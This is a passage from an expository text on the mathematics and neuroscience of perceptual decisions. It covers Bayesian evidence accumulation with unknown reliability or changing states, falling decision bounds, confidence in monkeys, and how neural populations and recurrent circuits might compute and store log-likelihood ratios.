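Someone who draws balls from one of the urns until one colour leads by five makes the same choices as someone who calculates the odds. A lead of five means odds of 32 to 1 if two thirds of the balls in urn 1 are black and two thirds of those in urn 2 are white, but only 7.6 to 1 if the proportions are 60 per cent. A person who counts the lead without knowing the proportions cannot tell which odds apply.

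Knowing the scale is useful when evidence has to be combined with other information, such as a prior. If upward motion has a prior probability of 80 per cent, the prior log-odds are 1.39 nats, and x should start at 0.69c²/A instead of zero. If the drift doubles, the correct starting point is half as far from zero. A well-practised animal might also find this point by trial and error, so better evidence that it knows the scale would be a correct adjustment to a new prior or a new reliability before it had time to learn from rewards.

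## Adding evidence when its reliability is unknown or the truth can change

In the basic drift-diffusion model, multiplying the running sum x by the constant 2A/c² gives the log-odds. This is correct only if the true hypothesis stays the same throughout and the decision-maker knows the strength of the drift. Most random-dot experiments mix easy and hard trials without warning, so the monkey does not know how strong the drift is on a given trial. Outside the laboratory, the truth can change, as when a predator arrives at a water hole that was safe a minute ago. In both cases, multiplying the sum by the constant gives the wrong log-odds, which can be corrected using Bayes' theorem.

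### The same sum at two different times

If the difficulty is unknown, "the dots are moving up" is a composite hypothesis that covers weak, moderate and strong upward motion. Suppose that across trials the drift μ has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s², that a positive μ means "up", and that the noise constant c is 1. The probability of a path that reaches x after time t depends on μ only through the factor exp(μx − μ²t/2). Multiplying this by the prior, exp(−μ²/(2s²)), and completing the square gives a normal posterior distribution for μ, with mean x/(t + 1/s²) and variance 1/(t + 1/s²). The probability that μ is positive is therefore

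P(up | x, t) = Φ(x / √(t + 1/s²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

If s = 2 and the sum x is 1, the probability of "up" after a quarter of a second is Φ(1/√0.5), or 0.92, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.5 nats. After two seconds, the same sum gives a probability of Φ(1/√2.25), or 0.75, and log-odds of 1.1 nats. An observer who knew that the drift was either +1 or −1 would have log-odds of 2 nats at both times.

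The difference arises because a slow rise in x suggests a weak drift, as in Ratcliff's extended model. A pause also suggests a weak drift, so the log-odds shrink while x stays constant.

The decision-maker needs to remember only x and t, not the path that led to x. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues prove in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making* (2012) that this remains true when a bound ends some decisions early. The bound removes some of the paths that could have led to x, but all paths that reach x at time t provide the same evidence about the drift, so removing some of them does not change the posterior.

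### Why the bound may need to fall

With a known drift and a constant penalty for time, the best rule is to stop at a fixed probability of being right. The argument for that rule assumes that each new observation is as informative as the last, which is not true when the difficulty is unknown. Two observers in the example above might both give "up" a probability of 0.75, one after a quarter of a second and the other after two seconds. Over the next few milliseconds, the first observer's probability will typically move about twice as far as the second's, because the second has learned that the motion is probably weak. Waiting carries the same penalty for both but benefits the second less, so the second should accept a lower probability of being right.

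Drugowitsch and colleagues find the best rule by dynamic programming. They work backwards from a late time by which every decision must have ended. At each step they compare the expected reward for choosing now with the expected reward for waiting, minus a penalty for the time spent. The probability required for a choice falls towards one half as time passes. It falls faster if the penalty per second rises during the trial, if most trials are hard, or if the next trial begins soon after an answer.

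The limit on the probability can fall while the bound on x stays constant or rises. To keep the probability at 0.9 in the example, the bound on x would have to rise from 0.91 at a quarter of a second to 1.92 at two seconds. With a constant bound on x, later decisions are therefore less certain, and the best bound on x may rise before it falls.

This makes falling bounds harder to detect in behaviour, because when easy and hard trials are mixed, slow answers will be less accurate than fast ones even with a constant bound on x. A better test is to compare fast and slow answers at a single coherence. If the drift is the same on every trial of that coherence, slow answers will be as accurate as fast ones under a constant bound, but less accurate under a falling bound.

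Neurons could produce the same effect without lowering any threshold. Suppose two totals, one for each answer, race towards a fixed level, and a growing signal, which neuroscientists call an urgency signal, adds the same amount to both. As the signal grows, less evidence is enough to bring either total to the level. The best rule depends only on the current probability and the elapsed time, so the signal should grow in the same way at every coherence.

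### Do people and monkeys lower their bounds?

Drugowitsch and colleagues looked for falling bounds in earlier response-time experiments with random dots. The data came from two monkeys, which did 2,615 and 3,534 trials, and six people, who did about 560 each. They fitted a drift-diffusion model whose bound could change freely with time but had to be the same for every coherence. From the proportion of correct answers at each moment, they inferred how probable a correct answer had to be for the subject to stop. They then ran the dynamic programming in reverse to find what penalty for time would make this behaviour optimal.

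The inferred cost was nearly constant at first and then rose, after about 400 milliseconds in one monkey and 650 in the other. The experimenters had withheld rewards for very fast answers until a minimum time had passed, which might have produced this pattern in the monkeys. But the cost also rose, more slowly, for the human participants, who had no minimum. At a given coherence, the monkeys' accuracy declined at longer response times, as expected if the bounds fall. Recordings from LIP neurons also contained an urgency signal with a similar time course at all coherences.

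The inferred cost is not evidence that the subjects behaved optimally, because the calculation assumes that they did. The evidence against a constant bound is also weaker than it looks. Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted the constant-bound model by a method designed for accuracy and mean response times, then judged it on the full distributions of response times, where it did far worse than their own model. Their constant-bound model also left out variation in drift between trials of the same coherence, which can produce slow errors under a constant bound. Researchers who prefer constant bounds can point to many successful fits to behaviour and brain recordings in people and monkeys.

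Changing the penalty for slow decisions is a more direct test, because a subject who lowers the bound to save time should lower it faster when the penalty increases. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, tried this with four people who earned a point for each correct answer and lost one for each error. After at least ten sessions without time pressure, the experimenters began cancelling trials in which the participant had not answered by a hidden, randomly chosen deadline. They set the deadlines so that about one trial in ten would be cancelled at the participant's original speed, and they made a cancelled trial look like one that had ended because the participant's gaze had slipped.

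The participants became faster and less accurate. Kira and colleagues estimated their bounds without assuming a shape. They moved forward through time in steps of half a millisecond and, at each step, chose the bound that would end the observed proportion of decisions. The estimated bounds fell with time, more steeply after the cancellations began. The bounds differed in shape from person to person, but all came close to the best possible rule.

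This method also assumes that the drift is the same on every trial of a given coherence, so hidden variation in drift could explain some of the apparent decline. Such variation less readily explains why the decline was steeper when taking longer carried a greater penalty, so the result favours falling bounds, at least in these four people. In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) changed both the rewards and the quality of the evidence, sometimes during a trial. Their participants adjusted their stopping rules to predictable changes, but often only partly.

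### Betting on a decision

If the same sum is less reliable evidence after a longer time, a decision-maker should also be less willing to bet on it. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, let two monkeys avoid such bets. The dots moved for between 100 and 900 milliseconds, and the monkey then waited at least 1.2 seconds before answering. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the wait. Looking at it always earned a reward, about 80 per cent as large as the one for choosing the correct direction. Choosing the wrong direction earned nothing and led to a short time-out. The monkey could not know in advance whether the sure reward would be available, so it had to judge the direction on every trial.

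If we ignore the time-out, the sure reward is the better choice when the probability of being right is below 0.8, which is a log-odds of 1.39 nats. In the earlier example, an animal with a sum of 1 should bet on its decision if a quarter of a second has passed, but take the sure reward if two seconds have passed.

The monkeys chose the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned the sure reward down, they were more accurate than on trials of the same coherence and duration where it was not available. They must therefore have had some information about how good the evidence was on that particular trial, rather than having only learned to avoid stimuli that looked difficult. Their accuracy differed in the same way when the experimenters repeated the same sequence of dots, so some of this information concerned noise inside the brain.

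Kiani and Shadlen explained the choices with a model in which the monkey adds evidence up to a bound and takes the sure reward if the log-odds of being right are below a criterion. The model converts the sum and the elapsed time into log-odds by averaging over the possible coherences. They fitted its three free parameters to accuracy on ordinary trials and the frequency of sure choices. Without further adjustment, the model predicted accuracy on trials where the monkeys declined the sure reward, accounting for 95 per cent of the variation.

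They also recorded from 70 LIP neurons with one of the direction targets in their response fields. The neurons fired at a high rate before the monkey chose that target and at a low rate before it chose the opposite one. Before sure choices, the average rate was intermediate, even though the sure target had not yet appeared. The rates varied less across trials than they would have if this average came from a mixture of high and low rates. Random variation in a neuron's firing also helped to predict the monkey's choice after Kiani and Shadlen had removed the effects of coherence and direction.

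These results link confidence to the same activity that precedes the choice of direction, but they do not show that the monkeys calculated log-odds. Over more than 150,000 trials, the monkeys could instead have learned which combinations of firing rate and elapsed time usually led to a reward, as Kiani and Shadlen suggest.

A learned conversion will fail if the noise changes and the animal does not adjust. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016), Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen made the motion more variable without changing its average strength. Both people and monkeys decided faster and were more confident. Extra noise carries the sum away from zero sooner, and an observer who does not allow for the noise will mistake this for strong evidence. If the noise constant c doubles in the earlier example, a sum of 1 after a quarter of a second gives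 "up" a probability of 0.67, but an observer still using the old formula would put it at 0.92. Someone who measured each piece of evidence correctly in nats would not make this error.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recorded many LIP neurons at once in monkeys that chose when to answer, and found that activity shortly before the answer carried information about whether it would be correct. The final level of the winning total should not provide this information, because in such experiments the total should always end at about the same level. The kind of activity they recorded could produce the patterns of confidence seen in people.

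### When the truth can switch

The correction is different when the decision-maker knows how strong the evidence is but the true state can change. Suppose that there are two states, and that between one observation and the next the state switches with probability H, called the hazard rate. After the latest observation, the probability of state 1 is p. State 1 will be true at the next step if it is true now and does not switch, or if state 2 is true now and does switch:

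P(state 1 next) = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)H

P(state 2 next) = pH + (1 − p)(1 − H)

Divide the first line by the second, and write the old odds, p/(1 − p), as e^L, where L is the old log-odds:

odds before the next observation = [(1 − H)e^L + H] / [He^L + (1 − H)]

Dividing the top and bottom by H and taking logarithms gives the rule that Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, set out:

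log-odds before the next observation = L + log[(1 − H)/H + e^(−L)] − log[(1 − H)/H + e^L]

The weight of the next observation is then added as usual. If H is 0, the odds don't change between observations, and the rule is ordinary addition. If H is 0.5, the odds return to 1 each time, so only the latest observation counts. If H is 0.1, log-odds of 4 nats shrink to 2.05 before the next observation.

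| Old log-odds, in nats | H = 0 | H = 0.01 | H = 0.1 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 0 | −1.42 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.56 | 2.05 | 0 | −2.05 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.56 | 2.19 | 0 | −2.19 |

Weak beliefs shrink by a nearly constant factor, 1 − 2H, like the total in a leaky accumulator. Strong beliefs approach a ceiling of log[(1 − H)/H]. When H is 0.1, the ceiling is 2.20 nats, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the state has just switched, however strong the past evidence was. Unlike the bound in the SPRT, this ceiling does not end the decision. When H is above 0.5, a switch is more likely than not, so the belief changes sign at every step.

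The ceiling makes it easier to notice a change. Suppose that H is 0.1 and that ten observations each provide 1 nat for state 1, followed by observations that each provide 1 nat for state 2. An ordinary sum reaches 10 nats and changes sign only after eleven contrary observations. Under the changing-state rule, the log-odds level off at 2.75 nats and change sign after two contrary observations.

If evidence arrives continuously and the state switches λ times per second on average, H is λ dt over a short time dt, and the correction becomes −2λ sinh(L) dt. For small L, this is about −2λL dt, which is the constant-rate leak of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model. The leak removes outdated information here, although it would lose useful information if the truth were fixed.

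The units also matter more under the changing-state rule than in an ordinary sum, where doubling every weight doubles the total but does not change its sign. The rule's ceiling depends only on H, so weights in the wrong units lead to too much or too little forgetting. Someone who followed the rule closely would therefore need to know the scale of the evidence, or to have found a good substitute by practice.

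### People and rats in changing conditions

Glaze and colleagues tested the rule on 48 people. On each trial, a star appeared and the participant judged which of two triangles had produced it. Stars tended to appear near their source, so a star close to the midline between the triangles was weak evidence. The probability that the source switched was constant within a block of trials and ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across blocks. Nobody told the participants these probabilities.

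When the star was near the midline, their accuracy depended on how often the source switched in that block:

| Hazard rate in the block | Correct when the source had just switched | Correct when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.0% | 81.1% |
| Intermediate | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| High | 73.7% | 57.1% |

The rule predicts this trade-off, and also that it should nearly disappear when the evidence is strong, as it did. But the participants adapted less than they should have. When Glaze and colleagues estimated the hazard rate that each person seemed to be using, it rose only about 0.4 times as much as the true rate. People behaved as though switches were more frequent than they were when the true rate was low, and less frequent when it was high.

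A further 13 people watched random dots that reversed direction, on average either once every ten seconds or twice a second, and reported the final direction. With weak motion and less than 300 milliseconds since the last reversal, they were right 7 per cent of the time when reversals were rare and 40 per cent when they were frequent. So when reversals were rare, they almost always reported the old direction, and did so more often than the fitted rule predicted. With more time after the reversal, they were right 84 per cent of the time when reversals were rare and 70 per cent when they were frequent.

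In both experiments, the full rule fitted most people better than either a leaky sum without a ceiling or a perfect sum with a ceiling. In the triangles task, it fitted only slightly better than the perfect sum with a ceiling, and simulations showed that the task could barely distinguish the two. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that people discount old evidence more when changes are frequent, but only modest evidence for the exact formula.

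Rats also discount old evidence. *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment* describes rats that learned to judge streams of clicks whose source could change. They seemed to discount old clicks at about the best rate, when that rate was calculated to allow for noise in their hearing, which makes each click less reliable. They changed their rate when the experimenters changed the statistics of the clicks.

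Such forgetting may arise before the brain adds up the evidence. McGaughey and Gold (2026), in *Sensory adaptation supports flexible evidence accumulation during perceptual decision making*, recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area that responds to motion. They first showed monkeys motion that was either stable or changeable, then motion that the monkeys had to judge. The monkeys' choices looked like those of a leaky accumulator whose leak depended on the earlier motion. The MT neurons also adapted differently in the two conditions, so part of the apparent leak may come from changes in the evidence before the brain adds it up.

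### A changing total in human cortex

In *Adaptive Circuit Dynamics Across Human Cortex During Evidence Accumulation in Changing Environments* (2021), Murphy, Wilming and colleagues looked for the adjusted total in the brain using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields from the brain's electrical activity. Seventeen people watched a rapid series of small checkerboard patches in different positions. One of two sources generated the positions, and the source had a 0.08 probability of switching before each patch. The participants then reported which source was active at the end of the series.

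The participants were right 77.5 per cent of the time. An ideal observer who knew the hazard rate would have scored 81.8 per cent on the same patches. Adding up all the evidence without forgetting would have scored 73.9 per cent, and using only the last patch 71.8 per cent. The participants also gave extra weight to patches that suggested a switch. In a larger community sample, *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* reports that 77 per cent of people did better than adding up all the evidence without forgetting, and 88 per cent did better than using only the last patch.

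When someone prepares to move one hand, rhythmic activity over the motor areas differs between the two sides of the brain. Murphy and colleagues used this difference to track, moment by moment, which answer a participant was leaning towards. After a switch, the difference changed direction quickly, as the changing-state rule predicts and an ordinary sum does not. It also levelled off when the evidence was strong. On single trials, its correlation with the predicted log-odds was weak, with an average magnitude of 0.085, but significant in 16 of the 17 participants.

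Neither the behaviour nor the recordings can establish that the brain uses the exact rule. A perfect sum with a ceiling fitted the choices only slightly worse. Murphy and colleagues also simulated a network of spiking neurons with pooled inhibition. Although they did not fit it to the participants, its output correlated with the motor signal almost as well as the rule's did. Activity in such a network levels off because of how its neurons excite and inhibit one another, without any calculation of a hazard rate or a logarithm.

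In the visual cortex, fast rhythms followed the evidence from the latest patch, while slower ones followed the accumulated belief. The slower signal appeared later in the primary visual cortex than in higher visual areas, which suggests that it came back from areas closer to the decision. In another experiment, Murphy and colleagues compared hazard rates of 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.9, the influence of successive patches on people's choices alternated in sign, as the rule requires, and the feedback signal became weaker. Feedback that stabilises a belief would be of little use when the truth usually switches at the next step.

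### When the answer depends on two stimuli

A simple sum can also fail when the correct answer depends on a combination of facts. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* (Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends the drift-diffusion model to tasks with a context and a target, each with two possible identities. In one such task, a person sees a context and then a target, and gives one response if the two match and another if they don't.

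Their contextual diffusion model keeps a probability for each of the four pairs of context and target. If the observations of the two stimuli are independent given the pair, their weights of evidence add in the usual way. But each response is correct for more than one pair, so its probability is a sum over those pairs, and the log-odds of the response are the logarithm of a ratio of sums. For the matching task, with log-odds C for the identity of the context and G for that of the target, and all four pairs equally probable beforehand, this gives

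log-odds of a match = log[(e^(C+G) + 1) / (e^C + e^G)]

If C is 0, the log-odds of a match are 0 however clear the target is. If the context is certain, the log-odds of a match equal those of the target, and the model becomes an ordinary drift-diffusion model. If C is 2.20 nats and G is 4, the log-odds of a match are 2.05, the same as for log-odds of 4 nats with a hazard rate of 0.1. The arithmetic is identical because a belief about the present state holds at the next step only if the state does not switch, and with a hazard rate of 0.1, the log-odds against a switch are 2.20 nats.

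Shvartsman and colleagues use the model to explain results from several tasks, including the flanker task, in which people identify a target while ignoring distracting stimuli beside it. With a single set of parameters, the model reproduces the general pattern of results in different tasks. This is a weaker test than predicting each person's choices and response times, but it shows that one form of Bayesian accumulation can account for behaviour in tasks that psychologists have usually modelled separately.

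## How neurons could compute log-likelihood ratios

A codebreaker could look up the weight of each pair of letters in a table, but neurons receive spikes, and a count of five spikes in a tenth of a second is not itself a probability. Turning that count into a weight of evidence seems to require two stored distributions, which give how often the sending neuron fires five spikes when the motion is upwards and when it is downwards. Both would need constant revision, because a neuron's response also depends on other features of the stimulus and on the general excitability of the brain.

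In 2001, Gold and Shadlen proposed that the brain could avoid storing the distributions by comparing two neurons, or two groups of neurons, with opposite preferences.

### Two neurons with opposite preferences

Suppose that one neuron responds best to upward motion and the other to downward motion, and call their responses over the same short period x and y. When the motion is upwards, x has mean μ₁ and y has a smaller mean, μ₂. When the motion is downwards, the means change places. Suppose also that the responses vary independently around these means, with a normal distribution and the same variance σ². The weight of x in favour of "up" is then

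[(x − μ₂)² − (x − μ₁)²] / (2σ²) = [(μ₁ − μ₂)/σ²] × [x − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2]

The weight of y has the opposite sign:

[(μ₁ − μ₂)/σ²] × [(μ₁ + μ₂)/2 − y]

To interpret either response alone, the brain would need to know the midpoint (μ₁ + μ₂)/2. When the two weights are added, the midpoint cancels:

total weight = [(μ₁ − μ₂)/σ²] × (x − y)

Spike counts are often closer to a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The probability of x spikes when μ are expected is μˣe^(−μ)/x!. The factorial is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels, and the two weights are

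weight of x = x ln(μ₁/μ₂) − (μ₁ − μ₂)

weight of y = −y ln(μ₁/μ₂) + (μ₁ − μ₂)

total weight = ln(μ₁/μ₂) × (x − y)

For example, say each neuron is expected to fire 4 spikes for its own direction and 2 for the other. If the "up" neuron fires 5 spikes and the "down" neuron fires 2, their weights are 1.47 and 0.61 nats. The total is 2.08 nats, or 3 × ln 2, which gives odds of 8 to 1 in favour of "up". Counts of 7 and 4 give the same total, although four spikes from the "down" neuron would be evidence for "down" on their own. Each spike by which the "up" count exceeds the "down" count doubles the odds, as a matching pair of letters did at Bletchley Park.

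For Poisson neurons with steady rates, the weight of a spike doesn't depend on the length of the counting period, because μ₁/μ₂ is the ratio of the two firing rates. The brain can therefore add evidence over time by continuing to count spikes.

### Choosing is easier than knowing the odds

If the prior odds are even, the sign of x − y is enough to choose the more probable direction. The same rule still works if the brain becomes more excitable and both expected counts double, to 8 and 4. But an animal that relied on the "up" neuron alone, and still answered "up" whenever it fired three or more spikes, would now be wrong on 76 per cent of downward trials.

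This advantage does not depend on the exact form of the noise. If a response x from the first neuron has weight f(x), a response y from its mirror image has weight −f(y), and the total is f(x) − f(y). As long as f is increasing, the total is positive whenever x is greater than y.

Proportionality is a stronger requirement. It holds for normal responses with equal variances, for Poisson counts and for exponentially distributed responses. It fails for normal responses whose variance increases with the mean. With means of 4 and 2 and variances equal to the means, the total log-likelihood ratio is (x² − y²)/8, so responses of 5 and 2 give 2.6 nats and responses of 7 and 4 give 4.1, although the difference is 3 in both cases.

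The neurons must also be mirror images. If only the "up" neuron becomes twice as excitable, the total for Poisson counts is (x − y) ln 2 − 2. The total is then negative, and so evidence for "down", even when the "up" neuron fires two more spikes than the "down" neuron.

The problem of scale that affected a bound on the difference in spikes remains. Suppose that upward motion has a prior probability of 20 per cent, or log-odds of −1.39 nats, and the "up" neuron leads by three spikes. If the expected counts are 4 and 2, the posterior log-odds are 0.69 nats and the animal should choose "up". If the motion is weaker and the expected counts are 3.3 and 2.7, each extra spike adds only 0.20 nats. The posterior log-odds are then −0.78 nats, and the animal should choose "down" despite the same three-spike lead. The same problem arises when the brain combines the spikes with evidence of a different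 reliability, such as a sound.

### Weighing every neuron's spikes

An opposed pair leaves out the neurons that prefer other directions. Simply adding these neurons to the two groups brings in noise as well as information, and can make decisions worse. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006), in *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, worked out how much weight each neuron should get.

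Let fᵢ(θ) be the expected number of spikes from neuron i when the direction of motion is θ. This function is the neuron's tuning curve. If the neurons are independent and Poisson, and neuron i fires nᵢ spikes, the log-likelihood of direction θ is

log L(θ) = Σ nᵢ log fᵢ(θ) − Σ fᵢ(θ) − Σ log(nᵢ!)

The last term does not depend on θ, so it cancels in any comparison between directions. The middle term is the total number of spikes expected from the population. If the neurons' preferences cover all directions evenly, this total is also the same for every θ. Only the first term remains, so the log-likelihood is a weighted sum of spikes in which each neuron's weight is the logarithm of its tuning curve.

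For two directions, θ₁ and θ₂, the weight of evidence of a single spike from neuron i is

log [fᵢ(θ₁)/fᵢ(θ₂)]

This extends the result for the opposed pair to every neuron. The strengths of the connections can include the logarithms, so the receiving neuron only has to add its inputs.

Many neurons in area MT have bell-shaped tuning curves. Jazayeri and Movshon approximate each one with a curve proportional to exp[κ cos(θ − θᵢ)], where θᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction and κ sets the sharpness of the tuning. The logarithm of this curve is a cosine, so each spike contributes κ cos(θ − θᵢ) to the log-likelihood of θ. The table shows how much evidence one spike provides in two tasks when κ is 3, the value in their simulations.

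| Neuron's preferred direction | "Up" against "down", in nats | 6° left of up against 6° right of up, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6.0 | 0 |
| 30° left of up | 5.2 | 0.31 |
| 60° left of up | 3.0 | 0.54 |
| 90° left of up | 0 | 0.63 |
| Down | −6.0 | 0 |

In the coarse task, the neurons that prefer one of the two answers are the most useful. In the fine task, these neurons respond almost equally to both answers, so their spikes provide little evidence. A neuron tuned 90° away provides the most evidence per spike but rarely fires. Neurons tuned about 30° to the side of the actual motion contribute the most on average. Earlier models needed a separate rule for each kind of task, but here the change in which neurons are most useful follows from subtracting one log-likelihood from another.

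With cosine weights, two sums are enough to compute the log-likelihood of every direction. One adds up each neuron's spike count multiplied by cos θᵢ, and the other uses sin θᵢ instead. A brain that kept both sums could choose among two, four or eight directions without recounting the spikes.

### Populations that represent probabilities

Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed a related idea, the probabilistic population code, in 2006. The activity of the whole population represents a probability distribution over the possible stimuli, so no neuron has to represent a log-likelihood explicitly. Adding activity is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods.

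The scheme requires noise that is "Poisson-like", meaning that the probability of the spike counts n₁, n₂ and so on, given a stimulus s, has the form

φ(n₁, n₂, …) × exp[Σ hᵢ(s) nᵢ]

The factor φ can be any function of the counts that does not involve s. For independent Poisson neurons with evenly spread preferences, hᵢ(s) is the logarithm of the tuning curve. Now suppose that a second set of counts, m₁, m₂ and so on, arrives from another population or a later moment, with the same functions hᵢ and independent noise. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives a result proportional to

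exp[Σ hᵢ(s) (nᵢ + mᵢ)]

A third population that adds the spikes neuron by neuron therefore represents the likelihood given both sets of observations. In 2008, Jeffrey Beck and colleagues applied this to the random-dot task. In their model, LIP sums the spikes from MT over time. Each new spike updates the posterior, and no neuron has to calculate a logarithm or a normalising constant.

Such a code can also solve part of the scale problem. If a clearer stimulus doubles every expected count, hᵢ(s) stays the same, but there are more spikes to add up. In the opposed pair, raising the expected counts from 4 and 2 to 8 and 4 raises the average weight from 1.39 to 2.77 nats, while each extra spike is still worth ln 2. Unreliable evidence produces fewer spikes and so counts for less, without the brain needing a separate estimate of its reliability.

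This works only if reliability changes the number of spikes without changing the ratios between expected counts. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006) make a similar assumption in their supplement, that the strength of the stimulus may scale the tuning curves but not change their shape. Their other three assumptions are that the population covers all stimuli evenly, that the receiving neurons can treat their inputs as independent, and that the log-likelihood is linear in the spike counts, as it is for Poisson noise and several other kinds.

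Changes in motion coherence may well break the assumption about shape. The simulated MT neurons fire in proportion to coherence, reaching 60 spikes per second for fully coherent motion in their preferred direction, and barely fire for motion in the opposite direction. If we add a steady background of 10 spikes per second, a spike from a neuron that prefers "up" is worth ln(70/10), or about 1.9 nats, at full coherence. At 10 per cent coherence it is worth only ln(16/10), or about 0.5 nats, so a fixed connection strength cannot be right for both.

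Summing spikes also assumes that the truth stays the same. *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* points out that a changing variable is hard to track with a probabilistic population code, and develops a different code, in which groups of neurons produce random samples from the probability distribution. Counting their spikes gives a probability rather than its logarithm.

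### Correlated noise

Real neurons share some of their noise. For the opposed pair with normal responses, suppose that the correlation between x and y is r, whichever way the dots are moving. The total weight becomes

(μ₁ − μ₂)(x − y) / [σ²(1 − r)]

A positive correlation makes the difference more reliable, because the shared noise shifts both responses together and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. When two neurons have the same preference, a positive correlation makes their combined evidence less reliable, so their summed weight has to be divided by 1 + r, as with the correlated readings earlier.

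For two opposed groups of N neurons, let r be the correlation between neurons in the same group and q the correlation between neurons in different groups. The correct total is the one for independent neurons divided by

1 + (N − 1)r − Nq

If each group has 100 neurons, r is 0.2 and q is 0, the divisor is 20.8, so the hundred pairs provide only about as much evidence as five independent pairs would. If q is 0.1, the divisor falls to 10.8, because noise that both groups share does not reduce the evidence.

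In these symmetrical cases, an animal that ignores the correlation gets the sign right but is overconfident. By Turing's rule, the variance of the total in nats should be twice its mean, but when r is 0.2 and q is 0, the variance of the uncorrected total is about 42 times its mean.

In less symmetrical cases, correlation also changes the neurons' relative weights. Suppose a third neuron responds equally to both directions, but its noise has the same variance as the "up" neuron's and a correlation of 0.5 with it. Its response, z, provides no evidence by itself. When combined with x, it gets a negative weight half the size of x's, because a high z suggests that shared noise has raised x. Using z this way raises the average evidence by a third.

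Jazayeri and Movshon argue that the brain probably does not make such corrections. The correlations between neurons vary with the stimulus, so the right weights would depend on a stimulus that the circuit has not yet identified. Their model ignores correlations when it weights the spikes but includes them when it predicts accuracy, and the correlations reduce that accuracy substantially. If the brain also ignores correlations when weighting spikes, its total is useful for choosing but is not exactly a log-likelihood ratio.

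### Holding the total

Neurons in MT follow the motion from moment to moment, so some other circuit has to store the sum. Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues (2003) simulated the whole process in *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making*, assuming perfect storage. Two groups of 100 model MT neurons preferred opposite directions. One group of LIP neurons accumulated the "right" group's firing minus the "left" group's, and another accumulated the reverse. The first LIP group to reach a fixed firing rate, the bound, determined the choice. Mazurek and colleagues took most of the values from recordings and fitted only the bound to the monkeys' accuracy. The fitted bound was 15 spikes per second above the starting rate, which corresponds to a lead of about three spikes per MT neuron.

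Perfect storage is hard to explain biologically. Excitatory input to a neuron fades within a few milliseconds at the fastest synapses. It lasts about 100 milliseconds at synapses with NMDA receptors, which are among the slowest, but decisions about weak motion take several hundred milliseconds. Wang (2002), in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, proposed that neurons prolong the signal by exciting one another. If X is the difference between the activity of two groups, τ is the time constant of the synapses and g is the strength of the feedback, a simplified version of the circuit obeys

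dX/dt = −(1 − g)X/τ + evidence + noise

The leak now has an effective time constant of τ/(1 − g). The table shows how much of a piece of evidence remains after one second when τ is 100 milliseconds.

| Feedback g | Effective time constant | Share of the evidence left after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 seconds | 0.005% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 seconds | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1 second | 37% |
| 0.95 | 2 seconds | 61% |
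| 1 | infinite | 100% |
| 1.05 | none (the total feeds its own growth) | 165% |

Exact addition requires the feedback g to be exactly 1, just as the mutual inhibition model requires decay and inhibition to be equal. With slow synapses the balance doesn't have to be as precise, because a longer τ allows g to be further from 1 for the same effective time constant.

*Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (Boerlin and Denève, 2011) describes other spiking networks that represent whole probability distributions, follow a changing stimulus, and store accumulated evidence for much longer than the time constant of a single neuron.

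### Where the circuit departs from addition

Wang's full model is a pooled inhibition model built from spiking neurons, with one self-exciting group for each direction. At first the two groups fire at similar rates. Then one begins to fire faster, and the network settles into a state where that group fires at about 20 spikes per second and the other at about 3. This self-sustaining state, called an attractor, outlasts the stimulus, so the network can store its choice through a delay. But the firing rate during the delay is the same for weak and strong motion, so it doesn't preserve the log-odds.

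To find out how long the model keeps adding evidence, Wang reversed the direction of motion at different times in simulated trials at 6.4 per cent coherence. Without a reversal, the network chose the initial direction on 72 per cent of trials. An immediate reversal reduced this to 28 per cent, and later reversals had steadily less effect, as expected if the network adds and subtracts evidence. After about 700 milliseconds, a reversal made no difference. Much stronger evidence could still change the decision, and when the motion reversed after one second, the network always switched if the new coherence was above 70 to 80 per cent. If the network summed evidence exactly, one second of reversed motion at 20 per cent coherence would outweigh the first second about three times over.

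How well the network adds up evidence also depends on the strength of its connections. When Wang weakened the excitation within each group, the network accumulated evidence for only 200 to 300 milliseconds and could not remember a choice. When he strengthened it slightly, the network decided about twice as fast, and its accuracy at 6.4 per cent coherence fell from 72 to 60 per cent. When one group's internal excitation was 5 per cent weaker than the other's, the network chose the stronger group on 74 per cent of trials with no net motion. An observer with a prior of 74 per cent would do the same, but the network's bias is not based on evidence.

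Wong and Wang, in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, explained this behaviour by reducing the 2,000 model neurons to two variables, one for each group. A saddle point lies between the two attractors. It is an unstable equilibrium that the network first approaches and then leaves on one side or the other. The network moves slowly near the saddle, which gives evidence time to accumulate. Once it has moved away, its own feedback carries it further in the same direction, and new evidence has little influence.

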